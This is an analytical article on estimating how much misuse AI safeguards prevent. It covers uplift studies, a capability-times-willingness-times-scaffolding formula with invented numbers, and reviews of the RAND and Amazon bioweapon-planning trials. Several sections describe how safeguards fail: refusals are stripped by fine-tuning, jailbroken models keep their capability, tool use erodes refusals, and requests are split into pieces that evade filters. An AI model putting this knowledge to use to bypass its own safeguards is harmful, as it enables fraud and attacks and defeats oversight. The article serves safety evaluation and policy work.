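# How much refusal training, capability limits and tooling limits each reduce AI misuse

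## Misuse uplift and its three parts

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to defraud people or break into a computer network. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse harmful requests. Many companies also filter the model's inputs and outputs, check who their customers are, and sometimes decide not to release a model. These measures cost money and inconvenience legitimate users, so it matters how much harm each one prevents. In the simplest case, a model refuses to help a person do something harmful. How much harm has the refusal prevented?

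A refusal could prevent a great deal of harm or none, depending on what the person does next. Some people give up. Others use a search engine, find a book, download different software, pay someone who knows how, or try another model. If one of those works about as well, the refusal has only delayed them by an afternoon. A count of refusals is therefore a poor measure of harm prevented.

### What uplift measures

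A better measure is misuse uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available to them. Researchers estimate it with uplift studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison between people who attempt a task with an AI system and people who attempt it with a relevant baseline, such as the internet without AI.

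Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn the idea into a risk calculation. A developer estimates the risk in three cases: it never deploys its AI assistant, it deploys a version that answers everything, or it deploys the same assistant with safeguards. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. The risk that safeguards prevent is the unsafeguarded risk minus the safeguarded risk, which answers the question about refusals.

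Other researchers measure uplift as a ratio rather than a difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the expected probability without it. Either measure works, but a ratio can make a small change in probability look large when the baseline is close to zero.

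Uplift in phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or clicking harmful links, depends heavily on the baseline. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Heiding and colleagues used a system to automate both the research on targets and the writing of the emails. The system got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as human experts did, while ordinary phishing emails got 12%. For someone who could otherwise only send ordinary phishing emails, the uplift in clicks is 42 percentage points, or a factor of 4.5. For someone who already writes as well as the experts, the uplift is roughly zero, though the system would still save them time.

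An attacker also has more to do after a victim clicks a link before anything is stolen. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper, proposed a framework for judging added risk. Under this framework, a misuse study should establish, among other things, how large the existing risk is, how well existing defences handle it, and what evidence shows that the model adds to it. The paper found a 2023 study by Hazell of spear phishing (phishing aimed at a particular person) weak on existing defences and on evidence of added risk, because the study did not analyse how model-written emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems.

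Published figures for "uplift" may not be comparable, because organisations define the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives examples. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute reserves the term for gains by bad actors on harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's safety policy, which sets its danger thresholds at "material uplift" beyond publicly available research or tools but never gives a number for "material".

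### Willingness, raw capability and scaffolding

An AI system adds to harm only if it complies with the request, can do the task well enough to be useful, and has some way for its output to affect the world. A safeguard can change one of these properties without changing the others.

Willingness is how often a model goes along with a harmful request instead of refusing. A model with good refusal training will usually decline if someone asks outright for an email to steal passwords from a company's staff. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that a phishing email is just an email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write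 ordinary emails too.

This seems right for phishing but is less convincing as a general rule, since some requests are clearly harmful in any context, and the essay itself makes an exception for sexual images of children. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the more modest view that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that the choice should be judged case by case.

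Raw capability is what a model can do on a task when refusals and filters do not interfere. In phishing, that means how convincing the emails are. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that 70 participants rated model-written spear-phishing emails as less suspicious than real ones from the archive of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. People who saw the real attacks rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless mail, while those who saw the model-written attacks rated them 0.36 points less suspicious than harmless mail. This suggests that the writing no longer gives a phishing email away, although people rating emails in a survey may judge them differently from employees at work.

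It is easy to mistake unwillingness for a lack of capability, because the user gets no help in either case. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that the strongest models they tested on a harmful coding task failed because they refused, while weaker models mostly tried but were not good enough. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure willingness and capability separately. To measure willingness, they ask openly harmful questions and count how often the model complies. To measure capability, they use multiple-choice questions on related but harmless science and computing, and record which answer the model assigns the highest probability, so even a model inclined to refuse gets a score. They then multiply the two results to estimate how much dangerous help the model would give.

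Scaffolding is the code, tools, memory and coordination around a model that let it act over many steps. A chatbot with no tools can draft a phishing message, but a person still has to choose the targets, research them, send the messages and handle the replies. Spear phishing traditionally depended on slow manual research and writing, according to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of AI agents in cybersecurity, and agents that can search the web now speed up both. Even if the model is no more persuasive than before, one person can now run a campaign that used to need several people.

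None of these properties is harmful in itself. A marketing department also wants a model that can write persuasive emails and look up customers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls capability "value neutral" until someone with bad intentions uses it, and recommends that researchers start from an explicit model of the risk and derive their measure of uplift from it. An estimate for a lone beginner who wants the passwords of a particular firm is specific enough to be shown wrong, while one for "AI and phishing" in general would be close to meaningless.

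### Which safeguards act on which part

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts safeguards mainly by technique. Sorting them by the part of misuse uplift they change is more useful for estimating harm.

| Safeguard | What it does | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches a model to decline harmful requests | Willingness |
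| Classifier | A separate filter checks what goes into or comes out of the model, and can block it | Willingness |
| Data filtering | The developer removes dangerous material from the training data | Raw capability |
| Unlearning | Further training suppresses specific knowledge in a finished model | Raw capability |
| Withheld release | The developer keeps a model back, or delays it | Raw capability |
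| Limits on tools | The system restricts what the model can reach, such as files, websites or email | Scaffolding |
| Identity checks, monitoring and bans | The provider decides who may use the system and watches for abuse | Access to all three |

A couple of these placements are debatable. A classifier doesn't change the model's own tendency to refuse, but the user gets a "no" either way, so it makes sense to count classifiers and model refusals together. Limits on tools belong with scaffolding here because they restrict what the system can do, whoever is using it, though the Frontier Model Forum classifies them as access control. The most familiar limit is a sandbox, an enclosed environment that can, for example, keep an agent from posting to the internet. Sandboxes are effective, but Bengio and colleagues note that a sandboxed agent cannot do jobs that require acting in the world.

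Capability limits have a similar problem, because the knowledge that helps someone attack a computer network also helps someone else defend it. A developer that filtered out all such knowledge would have a much less useful model. As of mid-2025, developers relied more on safeguards applied after training, which were easier to implement and test.

Monitoring may give an analyst hundreds of requests from an account to review, and perhaps a real attack to compare them with, whereas a refusal has to be based on the current conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model. In the phishing case, one payroll reminder doesn't reveal misuse, but several hundred from the same account, in the names of different companies, probably would if someone were able to review them.

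### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface, so the provider can check every request. Clymer and colleagues describe how a cautious provider could use this access. Classifiers would screen each request and answer. Repeated suspicious requests would lead to a suspension and then a ban, and identity checks would make it hard to come back under another name. The provider would also pay people to report ways around the safeguards, and would retrain the model and its filters every 24 hours to block them.

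An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Almost nothing in the previous paragraph applies to such a model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that after release a developer cannot see how people use the model, trace abuse to a source, or take the model back. Websites that host the files can delete them, which puts off casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. The only remaining protection is what training put into the weights or left out of them. The download includes the effects of refusal training, but users can remove them with a little further training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats open-weight misuse as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse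 a release.

The contrast between hosted and open-weight models is less clear in practice. Some providers let customers retrain a hosted model through the programming interface, which can also override its refusals. The largest open-weight models, meanwhile, need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and alter, which keeps many people from doing it themselves. If someone stole a hosted model's weights, they would have everything that an open release provides, and possibly a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

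### Novices, skilled individuals and state-backed groups

What a refusal costs someone depends on what they were missing in the first place.

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Novices lack knowledge, so they need raw capability from a model. If it refuses and they cannot get round the refusal, they may have nothing comparable to use instead. Skilled individuals already know the subject but are short of time and labour, so scaffolding probably adds more for them. They are also much better able than novices to run an open-weight model and remove its refusals. State-backed groups have staff, money and in some cases their own models. They gain speed and volume from AI, and a refusal from any one company's chatbot is a minor inconvenience to them.

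Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar division in January 2024. Its report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted "significant uplift" in phishing and related deception for less-skilled hackers, though from a low base, and uplift one grade lower for organised criminals and capable states. For lateral movement (spreading through a network after breaking in), it predicted minimal uplift for the stronger groups and none for less-skilled hackers, because the work still depended on human expertise. That forecast is nearly three years old, and *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a summary of Anthropic's misuse reports by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that low-skilled attackers have since become more capable.

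The groups also trade with each other. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* predicted that skilled criminals would find ways around models' safeguards and sell them to novices "as a service". Tse and colleagues describe the open-weight equivalent, in which a professional team removes a model's refusals once and publishes the altered copy for anyone to download. A novice with access to either avoids the original model's refusals. An estimate that assumes novices work alone, using a chatbot with its safeguards intact, will therefore overstate how much harm refusal training prevents.

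## Setting up the estimate: how the three parts combine

The multiplication that Dombrowski and colleagues use to combine capability and willingness is a simple formula:

*effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate*

Here, accuracy stands for capability and the compliance rate stands for willingness. Multiplying them makes sense because a model that knows nothing or always refuses gives no dangerous help. A 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, a terrorism journal published at West Point, describes much the same relationship, in which capability sets the upper limit of the threat and willingness determines how far below that limit it falls.

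Evaluators have to ignore refusals when scoring accuracy, or the estimate counts them twice. Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers but refuses nine in ten requests, including test questions. The formula should give 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the evaluator marked each refusal as a wrong answer, accuracy would drop to 0.08 and the product to 0.008, ten times too low. The evaluator might also conclude that the model would be safe even without its refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid this by using harmless multiple-choice questions, which yield an answer even when the model's most likely reply is a refusal.

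They call the result "only a proxy measure". A more direct test would give the model realistic dangerous requests and have experts grade its answers, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk. A model that does well on the harmless questions may do worse on the dangerous ones, which would make the product too high. A model that knows nothing would also score about 25% by guessing among the four options.

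### Adding scaffolding

The formula describes a model that answers questions. For a model that can also act, the natural extension is a third factor:

*help = capability × willingness × scaffolding*

Here, scaffolding is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the task the system can support once the model is able and willing to do it. This is a simplification. For instance, a chatbot with no tools shouldn't score zero, because a person can carry out the steps it describes.

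A bigger problem is that tools affect more than the chance of success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* separates efficacy uplift from "volume uplift", the increase in the number of attacks someone can launch, and "target uplift", the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. A factor capped at 1 leaves out volume and target uplift. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Under this method, an agent that doubles the number of attempts doubles the expected damage, even if no single attempt is more effective.

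An estimate in dollars or lives requires something like the four-part version. The three-part product is easier to follow and is enough for comparing safeguards on one attempt by one person.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A person wants to carry out a harmful task, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how far they can get. Without AI they reach 0.20. A hosted model with no refusals would take them to 0.72 (0.8 capability × 1 willingness × 0.9 scaffolding). Their best uplift is therefore 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52.

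The provider now adds refusal training, which cuts willingness to 0.1. The hosted model's help falls to 0.072, a 90% drop that the provider could truthfully publish. But the person switches to a weaker open-weight model without refusals, which gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.45. Their uplift is now 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, so refusal training has prevented about half of the original uplift.

The switch is displacement, and the result depends almost entirely on what the person can switch to:

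| Open-weight alternative | Best score, hosted model never refuses | Best score, hosted model refuses | Uplift prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.52 (all of it) |
| Capability 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.27 (about half) |
| Capability 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |

The refusals are equally good in every row. In the middle row, the hosted model's help equals the open model's 0.45 once willingness falls to 0.625. Reducing willingness further, even from 0.6 to 0.1, would prevent no more misuse by this person.

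In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer to express uplift as a ratio, which falls from 3.6 to 2.25 in the middle row. The ratio is infinite for a person who could do nothing without AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny.

The example assumes that everyone who meets a refusal finds the open model and can run it. If only 40% switched to it and the rest worked without AI, average uplift would be 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, and refusals would have prevented about 80% of the uplift people would otherwise have had. The share who switch may well matter more than the refusal rate. It is probably low for novices working alone and high for skilled people, though sellers of ready-made access narrow the difference.

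The alternative is also not always the weaker option. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) measured how much models helped with romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft compared with web search. Current models generally gave minimal practical help, but open-weight models that had lost their guardrails through further training gave substantially more.

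Some companies have put displacement into their policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found safety frameworks that let a developer lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The arithmetic supports this for each company separately, but not for all of them together. Suppose two companies each host a model that gives 0.72, and there is no open-weight alternative. If only one company adds refusals, users go to the other and uplift stays at 0.52. If both add them, uplift falls to zero. Each company can correctly say that its own refusals would prevent nothing while the other has none, but if both act on that, uplift stays at 0.52 when they could have removed it together.

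### Dividing the credit among safeguards

Most systems have several safeguards. Because their effects multiply, the reduction credited to each one depends on the order in which they are added. For example, if the product starts at 1 and two safeguards each halve it, the first one added removes 0.5 and the second removes 0.25, even though they are equally strong.

When safeguards differ in strength, the order in which they are added can greatly change the reduction credited to each. In the worked example, suppose the provider can also limit the hosted model's tools, halving its scaffolding score. Adding this limit to a model without refusals cuts help from 0.72 to 0.36, a reduction of 0.36. Adding it after refusal training cuts help from 0.072 to 0.036, a reduction only a tenth as large.

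Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when several risk factors cause one disease. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites a case in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust accounts for the remaining 10.0%. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, show that the order changes each factor's share but not the total.

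The usual way to divide the credit is to average each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding them, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Two safeguards that each halve the product get 0.375 each, adding up to the 0.75 they remove together. In the unequal case, refusals get 0.486 and the tool limit gets 0.198, adding up to the reduction of 0.684.

Averaging allocates the reduction fairly, but a developer usually wants to know how much adding one measure would change. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse*, which applies the method to the barriers people face in contesting automated decisions, presents its averages as an allocation and "not as a causal claim". A developer that already has refusal training and is deciding whether to limit tools should expect a reduction of 0.036, not the averaged 0.198, which doesn't correspond to any actual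 decision.

Displacement complicates the split further. If the 0.45 open model is available, refusals alone cut the person's uplift from 0.52 to 0.25. The tool limit alone has the same effect, because 0.36 is also worse than the open model's 0.45, and using both safeguards still leaves 0.25. Two teams could therefore each correctly report that their own safeguard prevented about half of the uplift, but adding their figures would double-count one reduction.

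### When the factors affect each other

Multiplying separate measurements is safe only if changing one factor doesn't change the others, and often it does. Ferguson and colleagues give the medical example of a better diet, which also lowers blood pressure. A researcher who treats diet and blood pressure as unrelated will misjudge how much a later blood-pressure treatment adds.

Removing refusals can damage capability. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing them through further training typically made a model's answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, although another technique left quality about the same. The capability score for an open-weight model should therefore describe the altered copy that a misuser would run. For hosted models, the loss seems to be shrinking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports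 that getting past safeguards reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for the weakest Claude model tested and 7.7% for the strongest.

The evidence that scaffolding changes willingness is stronger. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matched requests in plain chat and with tools available. Of the harmful requests a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to unsafe tool use in the tool version. The tool versions were worded differently, which may explain part of the gap. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, kept the requests the same and changed the surrounding instructions and tools in stages. Refusals fell in all eight of their open-weight models even when the tools were only visible and the model was told to reply in conversation. When the model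 was told to use the tools, refusals were 15.5 to 84.4 points below the chat level.

Proprietary models show the effect too, though it was smaller in the one comparison here. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that average refusal failures rose from 22.1% to 26.3% in proprietary models and from 40.7% to 47.7% in open-weight ones.

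Capability and willingness can also move together. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put the same models into five scientific "harnesses", their word for the software around a model. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on direct harmful requests show how little one factor reveals about another:

| Setting for GPT-5.2 | Accuracy on science questions | Harmful requests that succeeded at least once in three tries | Product |
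|---|---|---|---|
| No harness | 62% | 2% | 0.01 |
| Harness that left compliance unchanged | 76% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Harness that raised both | 68% | 20% | 0.14 |
| Harness that lowered accuracy | 28% | 72% | 0.20 |

The last column multiplies the other two and is only a rough guide, since general science questions are a poor stand-in for the harmful task. Even so, the harness that reduced the model's accuracy the most produced the highest score. An evaluator who had measured the bare model and multiplied by a scaffolding factor between 0 and 1 would have predicted a fall. However, some combinations of model and harness left harmful compliance unchanged or reduced it.

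Tooling can also change which requests the model receives. If the surrounding software sends the model a large job in pieces, the model may never receive anything that looks harmful. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this "request segmentation" among the persistent problems for refusals. A compliance rate for openly harmful requests is then the wrong number to multiply by.

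Repeated attempts cause a subtler error. A willingness of 0.1 means that one request in ten succeeds, and the worked example treats that as one-tenth of the help, but a person who can ask again may get more. In the last row of the table above, 50% of individual attempts succeeded, while 72% of requests succeeded at least once in three tries. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, the figure would have been 87.5%. The model must have refused some requests much more consistently than others, so neither the single-attempt rate nor the coin-toss calculation gives the correct success rate for repeated attempts.

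The same goes for a stack of safeguards. Suppose two filters each let through 10% of harmful requests. Multiplying gives 1% for the pair, but Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the full formula for two filters that see the same inputs:

*share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that pass each filter, and ρ is the correlation between the filters' failures. If ρ is zero, the second term is zero and multiplying p₁ by p₂ gives the right answer. If ρ is 0.5, the two filters let through 5.5%, more than five times as much as when ρ is zero. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards and found that estimates built from separate measurements were lower than what got through the full stack in every comparison precise enough to judge. The separate measurements also led to an estimate that the stack would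 refuse 60% of harmless requests, when it actually refused 83%.

A better approach is to make each factor conditional on the one before. Murray and colleagues describe a formula of this kind by Wisakanto and others, which multiplies the probability that a capability exists by the probability of misuse given that it exists, and by the probability of harm given the misuse. Multiplying conditional probabilities doesn't require the factors to be independent. It does require measuring willingness with the tools attached, and capability in the state in which the model complies. This takes more work, because every new combination of model and tools needs its own test.

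### What an estimate has to specify

Most disagreements about how much misuse a safeguard prevents probably arise because people assume different inputs without writing them down. A defensible estimate specifies the actor, the task, the baseline, the alternatives and the date.

The estimate specifies the actor first because people differ in what they can do without AI. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder on which every actor already has some rungs and AI supplies some of the missing ones. In the worked example, a skilled person who reaches 0.60 without AI gets an uplift of 0.12 from the unguarded hosted model, and refusals remove all of it because the open model doesn't help them. For the person who starts at 0.20, refusals remove about half of the uplift, or 0.27. Percentages reported without the starting points would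 rank these cases in the wrong order. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend that studies state in advance how familiar participants are with the model and what scaffolding they have.

"Cyberattack" is too broad to treat as a single task. Murray and colleagues combine types of attacker, target and method, which gives 560 combinations in their cyber example, and model only the most plausible and important ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise proposes separate models for representative scenarios that account for how the developer releases the AI model.

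The baseline needs its own evidence, such as historical attack rates and case studies. To test their expert review of baselines, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer in one field.

The baseline can also change as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent in saying which they use. If five open-weight releases in a row each raise the best available help by 0.05, it rises from 0.20 without AI to 0.45. The fifth release then looks minor, because it adds only 0.05 to what existing models provide, even though help is now 0.25 above the level without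 AI. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with no AI shows how far the risk has risen.

Comparing a model with existing ones is still the right way to judge a single release, provided the estimate lists the alternatives. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace et al. (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it and compared it with other open and closed models. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3 and was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology, so they judged the "net new harm" from release to be limited.

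That judgement, like any estimate of what refusals prevent, depended on which models people could get at the time. In the worked example, the refusals lose all their value when the open-weight model's capability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the hosted model has not changed. An estimate should carry the date of its comparison with the best open-weight model, and the release of a better one is a reason to redo the calculation.

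## Testing what models add to planning and computer work

The worked example used invented scores for what a person can do with and without AI. Researchers try to measure the real scores in uplift studies, and in the best of these they choose at random who gets to use the model. People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't, and without random assignment that difference would look like an effect of the model.

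### What each design choice measures

How well participants score without AI depends on who is recruited, not on the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large trial at Amazon on planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. For all but the nuclear plans, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have completed a degree in it. The researchers reasoned that someone with no training couldn't act on a model's instructions and that an expert wouldn't need them. They also argue that including experts would inflate the measured uplift, which seems wrong because random assignment would put experts in both groups. A trial of near-beginners is also a poor guide to how much a skilled person would gain.

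The control group usually gets an ordinary search engine. This is harder to arrange now that Google puts AI summaries above its results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had to keep their control group away from these summaries. A comparison with plain search also doesn't show how much misuse would shift to open-weight models. Measuring that would take a third group with access to such a model, and Amazon's trial had no such group.

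A trial with safeguards on measures a model's capability and willingness together, because participants get whatever the model knows minus whatever it refuses to provide. With safeguards off, the trial comes close to measuring only the capability that people manage to use. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a 153-person laboratory trial, used models without their safety classifiers. A developer that ran the same trial both ways could measure the safety gap as a difference in what people achieve, which is more useful than a difference in refusal rates.

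How much scaffolding helps depends on the model's own capabilities, and a trial that gives people a model inside an agent can't show whether the model or the scaffolding helped them.

The choice of graders and effect size determines whether the trial can detect a difference, though it doesn't measure any of the three parts. Graders who know which participants had AI may score them too high or too low. A small trial can miss a real effect and a very large one can detect a trivial effect, so it helps to decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

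### RAND's 2024 red-team study

RAND ran the best-known early trial with models from summer 2023, so its result is out of date, but its design is still worth knowing. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) formed 12 teams of three researchers, who played malicious groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had one of two unnamed models. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four biology experts and four security experts scored how feasible each plan was on a nine-point scale.

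Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans written without one, with a p-value of 0.64. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan scored high enough to count as a sound basis for an attack. Three extra teams brought the total to 15, but the p-value covers only the original 12.

RAND's study had only twelve teams, so its estimate is imprecise. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better, on a scale from 1 to 9. An improvement of 0.8 points is 10% of the scale's range, which is the size Amazon later called material, so the study could only just rule out a material improvement by that standard.

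The result is harder to interpret because the models' safeguards were on. One model refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other refused less often, but working around its guardrails and checking its answers slowed people down. Mouton and colleagues concluded that attack planning was beyond the models' capabilities. The chat logs suggest that the safeguards were at least part of the reason for the result, but the trial could not separate their effect from that of limited capability.

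The extra teams' results hint that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had AI. A team of people skilled at getting round refusals produced the highest-scoring plan, but this is weak evidence that refusals had held the other teams back. When Mouton and colleagues went through that team's logs, they traced the biology to careful reading of academic papers and found that the model had contributed little. The team's plan also didn't go through the discussion among graders that lowered every other plan's score by more than half a point on average. Two teams that had a model but no biology or AI experience came last and third from last.

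Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating this study and another early experiment as conclusive. He thought their limitations made them more useful as lessons for designing later trials.

### Amazon's threshold study

Amazon's trial, published in July 2026, avoided several of these problems. It tested a frontier model before release, with 527 non-expert participants (the group sizes in the paper add up to 531). Each participant received a scenario with a target, a budget and an attacker profile, and wrote a plan meant to cause at least 100 casualties or, in the nuclear case, to obtain and smuggle material.

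One group planned for a day with only a search engine. A second group did the same, then revised its plans with the model on a second day. The third had the model from the start. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues measure "generative uplift", the model's help in writing a plan from scratch, by comparing first-day plans made with and without it. They measure "revisionist uplift", its help in improving an existing plan, by comparing the second group's plans before and after revision.

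At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or crime graded every plan without knowing whether its author had used the model. Staff removed telltale phrases such as "the LLM told me". Uplift counted as material only if some measure of plan quality rose by at least 10% of its range and the rise was statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures tested. These conditions had to hold for both generative and revisionist uplift.

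| Weapon domain | Participants | Model help rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivery | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 139 | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 120 | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 135 | 26% | 8% | No |

The delivery column is the average estimate, for plans written with the model, from whichever panel of experts was more pessimistic.

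In the chemical row, experts rated 69% of the model's help as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a PhD, yet the people who received it did not write materially better plans than people with a search engine. The ratings describe what the model can do, while uplift also depends on what people could find without it and how well they use its help. A developer that reported only the ratings would have caused alarm in all four domains, while one that reported only whether uplift was material would have left out that the model gave expert-level instruction in each.

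In the revisionist comparison, no group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement on the second day could come from the model, four more hours of work, or a fresh look at the plan. This ambiguity matters for the chemical domain, where revised plans improved on operational measures but not in technical content. Requiring both kinds of uplift protects against a false alarm here, because extra time on the second day can't explain a gap between groups on the first.

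Requiring both kinds of uplift also makes the test easier for a model to pass, because a model that was excellent at writing plans but useless at revising them would not count as giving material uplift. This could realistically happen, since Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues found at least one domain in which the two kinds of uplift moved significantly in opposite directions.

### The retest after mitigation

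Before releasing the system more widely, Amazon added adversarial examples to the model's core training to address the problems found in the trial, and it updated its content moderation. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested under the same framework, but they give no sample size, scores or refusal rates for the retest.

Both changes probably affect the model's willingness to help. If so, the retest is evidence that safeguards can reduce the help a non-expert gets from a hosted model to below a threshold set in advance. Few developers have published a similar result. But the two changes were introduced together, so we don't know how much each one contributed or whether either would have been enough alone.

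Passing also doesn't mean that uplift fell to zero. An improvement of 9% of the range would pass, and so would a larger one that wasn't statistically significant, which is more likely with fewer participants. Amazon also retested because one of four domains had exceeded the threshold, and only "slightly", according to the paper's summary. Results selected for being high tend to be lower on a second test, even if nothing has changed. Retesting the original model alongside the altered one would have shown how much of the fall came from the mitigations.

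The paper gives no sign that the retest covered people who are good at getting round safeguards or who could retrain the model. The model presumably still has the knowledge that earned the expert-level ratings, since training it to decline requests doesn't remove that knowledge. The retest therefore supports a lower willingness figure for non-experts using the hosted product, but not a lower capability figure for anyone.

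### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues found much larger effects on tasks that required answers instead of plans. They tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background worked through the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience mostly did one coding task each, with or without models.

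After statistical adjustment, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a difference of 12 percentage points and a ratio of about 3.4. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Multiplying a success rate by 4.16 will overstate the improvement.

The size of the effect varied by task. On a test of troubleshooting in virology, the average score rose from 0.051 without models to 0.277 with them. On a long virology design task, the scores did not differ meaningfully (0.534 with models and 0.582 without). Zhang and colleagues suggest that models made little difference there because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. If they are right, much of the models' help on other tasks was in finding the right source, and the uplift would be smaller for anyone who already had it.

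Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the models scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253, so the novices left much of the models' capability unused. Such a trial may therefore understate what the same models would add once people learn to use them or software takes over more of the work.

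The small cohorts are a more serious limitation than the confidence interval suggests. Six of the eight benchmarks used the same ten people, who included graduates in English, psychology and film. Each person answered many questions, so the results are fairly precise for those ten, but they are weak evidence about novices in general.

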